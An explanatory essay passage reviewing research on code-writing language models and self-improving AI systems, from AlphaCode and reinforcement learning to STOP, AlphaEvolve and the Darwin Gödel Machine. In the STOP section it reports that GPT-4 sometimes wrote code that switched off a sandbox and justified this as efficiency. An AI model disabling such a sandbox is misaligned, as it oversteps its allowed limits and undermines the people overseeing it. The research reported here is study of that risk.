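In simulations of ten contests with more than 5,000 participants each, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3 percent, roughly the level of a median contestant. Selecting among its attempts made the system much better than its typical attempt, but it remained well below the best programmers whose submissions it had learned from. Li and colleagues also reported that the model's loss on unseen solutions was a poor guide to how many problems it solved. Prediction training rewards a model for giving some probability to every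 solution people wrote, but solving a problem requires only one solution that works.

The number of candidate programs needed can grow quickly with program length. Aaronson, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, reported a colleague's observation that a million candidates is roughly exponential in the number of lines in AlphaCode's programs. This is the same problem of accumulating errors, and sampling whole programs avoids it only when the programs are short.

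### Rewarding what works

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses the tests to improve the model itself. After the model has made several attempts at a problem, the training code makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. If x is the problem, y an attempt and r equals 1 when the attempt passes and 0 otherwise, training tries to increase

J = Σᵧ p(y | x) · r(x, y)

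This formula includes no human-written solution. A model that maximizes it writes only programs that pass, including programs that no person would have written.

OpenAI described the results of such training in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, using only those held after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o is a language model without the extended reasoning that OpenAI trained into o1 and o3. OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 further reinforcement learning on programming to prepare it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students.

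| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with a full selection procedure designed by people | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

At the Olympiad, o1-ioi generated thousands of candidate programs and used an elaborate procedure, much like AlphaCode's, to choose 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 out of 600 points, placing in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, with a simpler rule for choosing among about 1,000 candidates, and o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

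o3 had also picked up a way of checking its own work. On problems where a correct answer was hard to recognize, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs. A finished contest submission has no reason to include this step, so a model trained on submissions alone would see little of it. OpenAI attributes the habit to reinforcement learning. The comparison between models is not a clean experiment, because o3 also had far more computing power behind its training than o1.

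*SWE-RL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the history of open-source projects. The model received a problem report and the relevant code, reasoned about the problem and proposed a change. Its reward was based on how closely the change resembled the human developer's, which meant the code didn't have to be run. The model was still trained to imitate the developer's result, and a correct fix written differently earned less than it should have. But the records didn't include the developer's reasoning, so the model had to find its own way to the change. This partly answers Newman's complaint that finished code doesn't show the work behind it.

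Newer systems still combine several of these methods. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a small model that learned first from worked solutions, many of them synthetic, and then from reinforcement learning with rewards from running code. Both stages raised its score on the 2025 Olympiad with a single submission, but it reached gold-medal level only with a procedure that revised its answers over up to 50 submissions. The team trained a larger model on worked solutions alone, without reinforcement learning, which is still prediction but with better-chosen text.

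### Whether the reward adds ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem. With enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. They concluded that the training mostly made the model quicker to find solutions the base model could already produce, while narrowing the range of solutions it tried.

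An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose half the problems in a set are easier and half are harder, and a base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each easier problem per attempt and a 1 percent chance of solving each harder one. Training raises the first chance to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. The share solved at the first attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model solves nearly all of them and the trained model solves only half.

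Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that base models sometimes reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, so allowing many attempts overstates their ability. When they counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models. This objection applies less to programming when the tests are thorough, because a lucky guess rarely passes them. But many test sets aren't thorough. Li and colleagues examined 50 HumanEval solutions that had passed and judged 30 percent of them wrong. A model with hundreds of attempts has more chances to pass such tests with a wrong solution.

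Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) challenged the findings of Yue and colleagues more directly in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the base model had failed to solve no matter how many attempts they gave it. If this holds for larger models, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes more from short or narrow training than from the method itself.

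Part of the disagreement is about what "could already produce" means. A base model sampled at ordinary temperature gives every program some probability, so the phrase means little without a stated number of attempts. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi scored 362 at the Olympiad, slightly above the gold threshold. o3 scored higher with 50. Even if o3 had gained nothing except a higher chance of finding what o1-ioi found rarely, it would have cut the number of submissions by a factor of 200. One success in 10,000 attempts may be good enough in a contest, where a test takes seconds, but it is useless when each attempt is a new way to train a large model.

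Still, Yue and colleagues point to a real constraint, because a reward can only strengthen a success that occurs. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a million attempts have a 0.1 percent chance of producing even one. Training on easier problems may raise those odds, but a suitable series of easier problems may not exist.

### Learning on the job

A programmer who joins a project keeps learning for months, whereas developers normally freeze a model's weights before anyone uses it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says the usual remedy is to retrain the model on both the old material and the new, which is slow and expensive. The researcher Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning through imitation. A person's brain changes as they learn, but a model trained to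 imitate that person has to reproduce the effects of those changes with fixed weights, using only the text it is given and the temporary values it computes while processing that text.

In principle, a good enough imitation of a learner also learns. To predict what a programmer types on her tenth day, a model has to use what she saw during the first nine. If δ were zero over the whole period, the work the model generated for the tenth day would show as much learning as hers. Byrnes questions how close a network with fixed weights can come to this.

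Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asked to build on them. He predicts that it would fail, because the subject consists of concepts that only make sense in terms of other concepts. A model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks that is too few steps to get from knowing nothing about matrices to understanding eigenvectors. In his view, writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of them from scratch on every pass, as it would the textbooks.

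One commenter under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* replied that notes get around the limit. The model can write down a conclusion that took all its layers to reach as a plain explanation, and its early layers can then build on it. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, though the commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and that such training might be inefficient. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Agents that complete a week's worth of human work don't settle the question, because most such work uses concepts that were already in the training data.

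The same commenter suggested that automating AI research may not require much learning of this kind, since statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts. Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models can never reach superintelligence. He also excludes systems that repeatedly turn their experience into training data and update their weights, because their learning comes from the training code. This exclusion largely covers the Codex loop, in which the model writes training code and each round produces new weights, so his objection applies mainly to what a fixed model can work out between rounds.

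### How much prediction remains

Current coding agents still write one token at a time, but after reinforcement learning their probabilities no longer estimate what a person would type. They were first trained to predict what programmers write, and now they do so only partly. An agent that writes a slow second program to check its first does so because this was rewarded in training, whether or not many programmers do the same.

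Reinforcement learning must still start from a model trained to predict code. AlphaCode had a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, so the chance of producing a particular 20-token program by drawing tokens at random is about 1 in 10⁷⁸. Reinforcement learning that started from random text would almost never produce anything to reward. Prediction makes working programs common enough for tests to identify them and for further training to make them more likely.

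How far a model can surpass the programmers it learned from therefore depends on the task. When a program can easily check the result, the model isn't firmly limited by the skill of the average programmer who wrote public code, or even of the best. Choosing a sound design for a large system, or deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing, can't be checked this way. For these decisions, a model depends much more on human examples and preferences, and the quality of the programmers it learned from still matters a great deal.

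## What counts as an AI system's own code

A language model's ability to program is in its weights, which programmers don't write by hand. The largest Codex model has 12 billion of them. Writing out the weights of a successor that size would take 48 billion tokens, at perhaps four tokens per number, and nothing in public code would help the model choose the numbers. Predicting a programmer's output therefore doesn't directly yield better weights. If Premise 2 holds, it is because of the code around the weights, which programmers do write.

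### The layers of the system

The table divides an AI system into five layers. Kernels are the low-level routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip.

| Layer | Can a programmer's output change it? | When does the change take effect? | What does a test cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only by running a program that trains or alters them | When someone loads the new weights | Training, then a benchmark |
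| Training code | Yes | After the next training run | A training run, from minutes for a tiny network to weeks or more for a large one |
| Kernels | Yes | The next time the software runs | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Training data | Yes, because programs can collect, filter or generate it | After the next training run | A training run |
| Scaffold | Yes | On the next task | A set of trial tasks with the same model |

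A programmer can change every layer by writing text, at least indirectly. The layers differ more in how long a change takes to have an effect and how much work it takes to tell whether the change helped. An engineer can put a new kernel into use the same day and check its output against the old one's, but a faster kernel only makes it cheaper to train or run the same model. Rewriting the scaffold also leaves the weights unchanged. To get a more capable network, someone has to change the training code or the data, or spend more on computing, and then train the network.

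One decision can involve several layers. In an episode from *Athanor* (2026), an agent was training a language model with reinforcement learning. After 25 training steps, it found that the model's answers were still being cut off when the model always chose the most probable token. The agent rewrote the loop that generates practice attempts so that the model would choose tokens this way in a quarter of them. It also removed the larger logic puzzles from the training problems and stopped the run, which had lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes. The agent made the edits in one turn, but it needed another training run to find out whether they helped.

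### Programs that print themselves

Access to its own code might seem to be the main thing a system needs in order to improve itself. Quines show how little such access achieves alone. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading the file that contains it. Here is one in Python:

```
x = 'x = {!r};print(x.format(x))';print(x.format(x))
```

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap marked `{!r}`. The final command fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which matches the original program character for character.

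In *GPT can write Quines now (GPT-4)*, Critch (2023) asked GPT-4 for a script that prints "Hello world" when run normally and its own source when run with the option `-s`, without reading from disk. GPT-4 succeeded on the first attempt. Commenters disagreed about how new this was. The template trick for writing such scripts was already on the web, though nobody found a copy of this particular script. One commenter got the older ChatGPT to write an equivalent after pointing out that its first answer broke the rules.

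A quine is a program that prints its own source code, so it has complete access to that code but doesn't improve it. An engineer could make the training script from the first section print itself too, and it would still train the same network. Coding agents can read the script by opening the file, so the difficulty is in knowing what to change.

### The introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (July 2026) offer a conjecture that gives self-access a larger role. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. His self-reproducing machine follows a blueprint to build a new machine, then gives it a copy of the blueprint. A quine uses its template in the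 same two ways.

Zhang and his co-authors propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. In their formal model, a program e obtains its own source code, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T is the simulator, V the evaluator and M the part that modifies the source. The successor e′ then repeats the process. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that there are programs that can use their own source in this way. The conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts from a program with this structure.

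The model assumes that the program can recover its entire source code exactly, and that V and M always return an answer. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, so V judges only what happens during a simulation of at most T steps.

The model does not guarantee that successors get better. Zhang and his co-authors prove that a program of this type can reach any source code through a finite series of changes to itself. However, one of the lemmas they rely on uses a modifier that tries every possible string in order of length and an evaluator that accepts everything. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so in practice a program would never reach a better version this way.

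The paper finds no evidence that current language models meet the conjectured condition. A deployed model has no established way to read or control its own weights, which are far too large to fit in its prompt. According to the paper, an agent's self-description would have to cover both the scaffold and the model inside it, so an agent that rewrites only its scaffold modifies only part of itself.

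This is a weaker obstacle to the Codex loop than it first appears, because the necessity result concerns a finite, self-contained program that can modify every part of itself. The Codex loop relies on a file system to preserve the source and on a training program to produce the weights. Training a successor doesn't require a description of the old weights, because the training code and data are enough to produce new ones. A process that can change only some parts of the system may still improve it a great deal, but the loop needs a way to find good changes to the training code and data.

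### A few lines in a short program

Gwern Branwen's 2021 argument gives a reason to think such changes might be possible. He began with the limits of Codex. It could write a small standalone script, but professional programmers mostly maintain existing systems, where the difficulties come from subtle bugs, interactions between components and changing requirements. A tool that is 99 percent accurate may save little time there if a person still has to review all its work.

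Branwen appealed to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that a tool doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If writing new code takes 20 percent of a programmer's time, a tool that does it instantly makes the programmer only 1.25 times as fast. He predicted confidently that Codex would not make programmers even ten times as productive.

In his view, the code for deep learning was in many ways simpler. What a network has learned is in its weights, and the program that trains it can be a few hundred lines long. With existing libraries, a few dozen lines can define and train a model like GPT. Past breakthroughs often changed very little of the program:

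- One to three lines created the shortcut connections that let researchers train much deeper networks.
- One line set better starting values for the weights, and another replaced the function applied to each neuron's output. Branwen credited these two lines with making neural networks suddenly start working around 2009.
- About one line rescaled or gated the values inside a simple type of network that had previously performed poorly.

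Searching for such changes blindly is extremely wasteful. AutoML-Zero, an earlier system that evolved learning algorithms from basic operations, rediscovered some core methods, but much of its search went through nonsensical programs. A model trained on code has already learned what sensible programs look like. Branwen suggested that such a model could propose only plausible edits, and that a small amount of feedback from experiments could then select the few that work.

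He concluded that a model might be almost useless for fixing bugs in ordinary software and still be enormously valuable for ranking possible changes to a learning algorithm. The worrying consequence, he thought, was that there might be no warning before someone or something changed the last line of code, since a system could be 99.9 percent of the way to general intelligence and still be useless.

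### Maintenance came first

Coding agents instead became good at fixing the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified before any model that was poor at maintenance made a comparable breakthrough in learning algorithms. Fixing those bugs is much closer to maintenance than to writing standalone scripts. Three years after Branwen's post, a reader returning to it reported that a coding tool often fixed a bug on the first attempt when given the bug report, and wondered why recursive self-improvement had not yet taken off.

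Branwen had described a possibility, so this order of events doesn't refute him, but it does weaken the fear that models would revolutionize their own training before they became useful to ordinary programmers. The most likely explanation is that feedback is easier to get for ordinary software. Developers could train models on many software tasks with tests that run in seconds or minutes, while testing a learning algorithm requires a training run.

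This is also the main objection to Branwen's argument. Suppose there are 10,000 plausible one-line edits to a training script, and 20 of them help. Trying them at random takes about 500 experiments per success. If a model ranks the edits so that one in ten of its top suggestions helps, a success takes only about ten experiments, 50 times fewer. On a network that trains in five minutes, ten experiments take less than an hour. On the 12-billion-weight GPT-3, they would take thousands of petaflop/s-days. Branwen was right that good ranking could save a lot of work, but the compute each experiment needs still determines how far the search can go.

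The size of a successful edit is also a poor measure of the work behind it. The three lines that create a shortcut connection don't show the changes that researchers tried and dropped. Newman's complaint about finished code applies to research too.

### A network that edited its own definition

*Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models* (2022) describes a small system, built by Sheng and Padmanabhan, that edited the code defining its own network. They called it the first practical self-programming AI. The network began with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and eight attention heads, components that process text in this type of model.

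They generated training examples by taking the source code of similar networks and randomly changing one of four design settings. A typical example increased the width of a layer from 1,024 to 1,331. The model learned to turn the first version into the second. It then received its own source code, and the system repeated the following steps ten times:

1. The model generated eight modified versions of its source.
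2. The system discarded any version that didn't run, and trained each of the others briefly on 1,024 examples.
3. It kept the version with the lowest training loss, or the existing source if none did better.
4. It trained the network defined by that source and started again.

Later versions tended to reach a lower loss on the editing task. So a program can improve a network by changing the code that defines it, and the next version can continue the process. But the model had learned to imitate random edits, and even a perfect imitation of them would still be random, so a lower loss didn't make its suggestions any better. The improvement came from the selection step, much as it would have if an ordinary random-number generator had changed the four settings.

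Sheng and Padmanabhan also used the method to design image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose from about 20 to 70 percent, still well below the best results of the time. The best networks grew much larger over the rounds. Researchers already knew part of what the search found, that bigger networks do better.

### Faster kernels for Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, worked on the software used to train a leading model. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a search in which people supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write a function that scores the result. Gemini models receive earlier programs with their scores and propose edits. The system runs each edited program, stores its score and uses the better programs in later prompts.

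One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The chip divides each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size. The rule affected only how the chip divided the work, so a bad one could make the kernel slow but couldn't change the mathematical operation. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and kept the rest to test whether the rule worked more generally.

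With the new rule, the kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule experts had designed. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, so Gemini had helped to speed up its own training. Engineering time fell from months to days according to Novikov and colleagues, or from weeks to days according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Making the kernel 23 percent faster cut training time by only 1 percent because the kernel accounted for a small share of that time, a limit known as Amdahl's law. A 23 percent increase in speed reduces a kernel's running time by about 19 percent, so this one must have accounted for roughly 5 percent of training time, and even an infinitely fast replacement would have saved no more than that. Further gains have to come from other kernels or other layers. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average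 of 0.7 percent of the computing resources across Google's data centers, and it sped up a kernel for attention, a core operation in language models, by up to 32.5 percent.

These problems suited the system because a program could score every attempt. Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each candidate. If the hardware runs at one petaflop/s, this is about 4 petaflop/s-days, far less than it took to train the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3. That much compute is enough to test a kernel or a small network, but not to train a leading model for each proposed edit.

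A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving its quality. This would be a much larger gain than Gemini's, though Google DeepMind doesn't say how well optimized Klarna's code was beforehand.

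Similar searches no longer require access to Google's system. *Waypoint* (2026) describes using OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to find tiling rules for ordinary processors. The search scored each rule against the best tile sizes from a slower, exhaustive method, so feedback took little compute.

### Edits to small training scripts

Branwen's idea got a more direct test in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch. Its coding agent edits one file of about 630 lines, which contains a small GPT model, its optimizer and its training loop. After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better, and otherwise discards it. A person writes the agent's instructions in a separate file, and the agent can't alter the code that prepares the data and measures the result.

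Karpathy let an agent run for two days, and Fortune (2026) reported that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. Applied together to a larger model, the changes cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11 percent. This partly answers the objection about cost, because experiments on a small network found changes that helped a bigger one. But both networks were tiny by current standards, and a change that still helps after one doubling in depth may not help after many more.

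The changes were modest. A record of one autoresearch run, published on the website Garry's List, shows 15 improvements from 83 experiments. The agent halved the batch size, adjusted several learning rates, added a short warm-up period and shortened the stretch of text that some layers could attend to. Many edits changed a single number. Some of the improvements may also depend on the five-minute limit. For instance, halving the batch size let the model take more training steps in the time available, which could matter less in a run lasting weeks.

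When gains are this small, some may be due to chance. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that ran 75 experiments on the same kind of script and kept seven improvements. Together, these reduced the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text from 0.995 to 0.978. That reduction is about 17 times the typical variation between runs with different random starting points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But one of the seven, which changed a setting from 5 to 4, gave a reduction of only 0.0011. This is about the same as the typical variation of 0.0010, so a single comparison could easily have produced it by chance.

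*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-style systems on mathematics and programming-contest problems. The most common kind of edit tuned a numerical setting, but structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only four to six edits from the starting point.

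The runs didn't involve training language models, so the proportions may differ for that task. But the pattern fits Branwen's view that a few edits produce most of the improvement, and it shows that a search can waste many attempts before finding them.

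## Agents that store and rewrite the programs around a fixed model

A program that a model saves to disk remains after the conversation ends. An agent that saves programs and runs them later is the most literal case of a predictor writing its own future code. It is also the easiest case for Premise 3, because later runs can call the saved programs directly.

Suppose a type of task needs five routines, and the model writes each one correctly 20 percent of the time. If a test catches every mistake, the model needs about 25 attempts to get all five working. Over a hundred such tasks, a model that rewrites the routines each time makes about 2,500 attempts. A model that saves them makes about 25, and then only has to write calls to them. A call takes far fewer tokens than the routine itself, so there are fewer places to make an error.

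Stored programs also avoid part of Byrnes's objection to notes, because a model can call a program without working out again how it works. The scaffold does need to list the saved programs in the prompt or offer a way to search them, so that the model can find them. However, a bug in a saved program affects every later task that calls it.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, built up a skill library in this way. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes Voyager as showing that a language model can improve the programs available to an agent and so help it explore. Live-SWE-agent (2025) applies a similar idea to software repair. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it changes its own scaffold while running, mainly by developing new tools.

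Researchers can measure what stored code contributes by running the same model with and without it. Experiments on agents that rewrite their scaffolds allow this comparison because the model stays fixed and only the code around it changes.

### An improver applied to itself

STOP begins with a short program, written by people, called an improver. The improver receives a piece of code and a function that scores it. It asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, Zelikman and colleagues gave it to itself as input:

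Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here L is the language model, which never changes, and Iₜ is the improver after t rounds. The function û scores an improver by the quality of the solutions it produces for a set of tasks. This assumes that a program good at improving solutions will also be good at improving improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that it may not be.

The main task used strings of ten binary digits. A hidden rule labeled each string by whether the digits at certain positions added up to an odd or an even number. The program had to predict the labels of new strings from examples, a few of them mislabeled. Over five runs with GPT-4, average accuracy on fresh problems rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement.

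Zelikman and colleagues then used one of the improved improvers, unchanged, on five other problems. It beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on 3-SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

GPT-4's most common proposal was beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and builds on each of them. It also wrote genetic algorithms, and a version that split a program into functions and improved them one at a time. These are mostly textbook methods, so GPT-4 invented only their application to language model calls. But researchers published some similar scaffolds only after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so it is unlikely to have simply copied them. Many of the proposals could never have worked. For instance, some of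 the genetic algorithms changed random characters in a program, which almost always breaks it.

With weaker models, the same loop lowered average scores. GPT-3.5 started at 65 percent, slightly ahead of GPT-4's 61, but its average fell over the rounds, and only 3 of its 25 runs improved by at least 3 percent. Its ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. One of its improvers had a small chance of replacing strings at random on each line, which did little damage to a short solution but more to the improver's own, longer code. Mixtral, a model with public weights, declined more slowly, partly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation. Rewriting a scaffold therefore helps only if the model is already a good enough programmer.

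GPT-4 also sometimes wrote programs that appeared to switch off a sandbox meant to limit what the code could do. It did so in 0.42 percent of 10,000 attempts to improve the original improver. When it explained this in a code comment, it cited efficiency or something similar.

### Editing a whole coding agent

STOP dealt with small programs for algorithmic puzzles. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let an agent edit its entire codebase and tested the agent on real software bugs. The agent mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for problems that needed more reasoning.

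After each round, the system tests the newest agent and stores its code and results in an archive. The best agent so far then reads the archive, chooses an improvement to its own code and makes it. The system ranks agents by benchmark score, which counts for half, and by speed and cost, which count for a quarter each.

Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent went from solving 17 percent of 50 SWE-bench Verified problems to solving 53 percent. Progress was uneven, with scores of 47 percent in round 9, 27 percent in round 13 and 53 percent in round 14. With only 50 problems, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. Choosing the best of 16 agents therefore probably inflates the result a little, but it can't explain a rise of 36 points.

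The original agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The agent soon wrote tools for editing selected parts, and in round 9 it added one that parses Python code to find where a name is defined. The SWE-bench score rose from 27 to 47 percent in that round, and the score on a test of finding definitions rose from 33 to 40. The tool probably helped, but it doesn't account for the full 20-point gain on SWE-bench, because the agent had already scored 38 percent in round 4 before its score fell.

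The five-minute limit on each problem may also have held the starting score below what the model could have achieved with more time, leaving room for easy gains. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early improvement came from changes that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper to run.

In a separate experiment on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the agent improved very little. On its own, o3-mini scored 87 percent on the mathematics and 79 percent on the science, while the agent built around it averaged 76 percent across the two. In many runs, the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the steps the agent added to encourage careful reasoning interrupted o3-mini, which had already learned its own way of reasoning.

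The researchers also found it difficult to get the agent to come up with new ideas. Its early choices strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to more ideas like it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the search from getting stuck by allowing new versions of the agent to be built from any working version. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The Darwin version uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

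The search starts from one simple agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view or replace whole files. The system then produces 80 new agents in the following way:

1. It draws a parent at random from the archive, favoring some agents over others.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a problem it failed to solve, and proposes one general improvement.
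3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 problems, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks among the top two, it faces another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

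w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of problems it solves and n is how many of its children can still edit code. An agent that solves 50 percent and has four such children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 40 percent and has none gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose it. This kept unpromising branches alive long enough to matter. Two steps on the way to the final best agent produced versions that scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

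The best agent solved 50 percent of the 200 SWE-bench problems, up from 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues ran a second search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, using o3-mini to solve the exercises. The score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the exercises used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is the better estimate, because the search selected the agent partly for doing well on the smaller set.

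Some edits let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a given string without rewriting the whole file. Others made it try a problem several times, take its earlier attempts into account and use a model to choose the best solution.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed. The Polyglot figures are for the smaller set.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
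|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most useful test of self-improvement, because its agents can get better at solving problems while the agent doing the editing stays the same. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and the full system gained 30, so a little over a third of the full gain seems to come from letting improved agents make further improvements. New agents also kept the ability to edit code more often in the full system (51.3 percent) than in this version (32.5 percent).

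This is some of the most direct evidence for recursion in these experiments, but the comparison is rough. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run with the starting agent as the only editor cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Without repeated runs of the other versions, it is hard to tell how much of an 11-point gap is luck.

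The archive mattered at least as much as the improved editor. Without an archive, the system gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Always choosing the best agent as the parent, as Robeyns and colleagues do, also reduced the gain on SWE-bench by about 10 points.

People and other models still did part of the work. The o1 model diagnosed the failures, and its prompt included the benchmark's private tests, which were hidden from the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and logs by hand and found no sign that the code contained answers to particular tests. People also wrote the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, which the agent can't change. *Gödel Agent* and *Hyperagents*, two systems cited in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), make the self-modification procedure editable too.

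### Judging an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that scores better on programming problems should also be better at improving itself, because editing its own scaffold is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent with a higher score may produce worse descendants than one with a lower score.

The system pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 problems, but its descendants solve only 20 of 100. Agent B solves 24 of 60, and its descendants solve 50 of 100. A's own score is higher, but the pooled success rates are 31 percent for A and 46 percent for B, so B is more likely to become the next parent. To choose the parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near its pooled rate and picks the agent with the highest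 number. The distribution is wider for agents with fewer results, which gives less-tested branches more of a chance.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives the Huxley system's score as 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench Verified problems. This score doesn't show that it searches better than the Darwin system, because the two were tested with different models and on different numbers of problems.

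*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley method of choosing parents but gives the agent more evidence. The Darwin and Huxley systems base each edit on one failed attempt at one problem. The Mendel system can also show an agent two of its own attempts at different problems, so that it can look for a weakness common to both. Or it can show how an agent from another branch tackled the same problem.

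A simple version of their argument shows why a second failure might help. Suppose an agent fails a problem that depends on eight parts of the scaffold, any one of which could be faulty. If it then fails a second problem for the same reason, and that problem uses only two of those eight parts, the fault must be in one of those two. An agent that repairs one of them at random has a one-in-two chance of picking the faulty part, up from one in eight. This works only if the failures have a common cause and the model can recognize it.

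Liu and colleagues compared the Mendel and Huxley systems using the same small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same starting agent. Each search made 24 edits and 200 evaluations. On 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, the score rose from 68.3 percent to 73.3 with Huxley and 78.3 with Mendel. The two results differ by three problems, which could easily be chance. The difference was much clearer on the Polyglot subset, where the starting agent scored 50.8 percent, the Huxley agent 77.9 and the Mendel agent 93.2.

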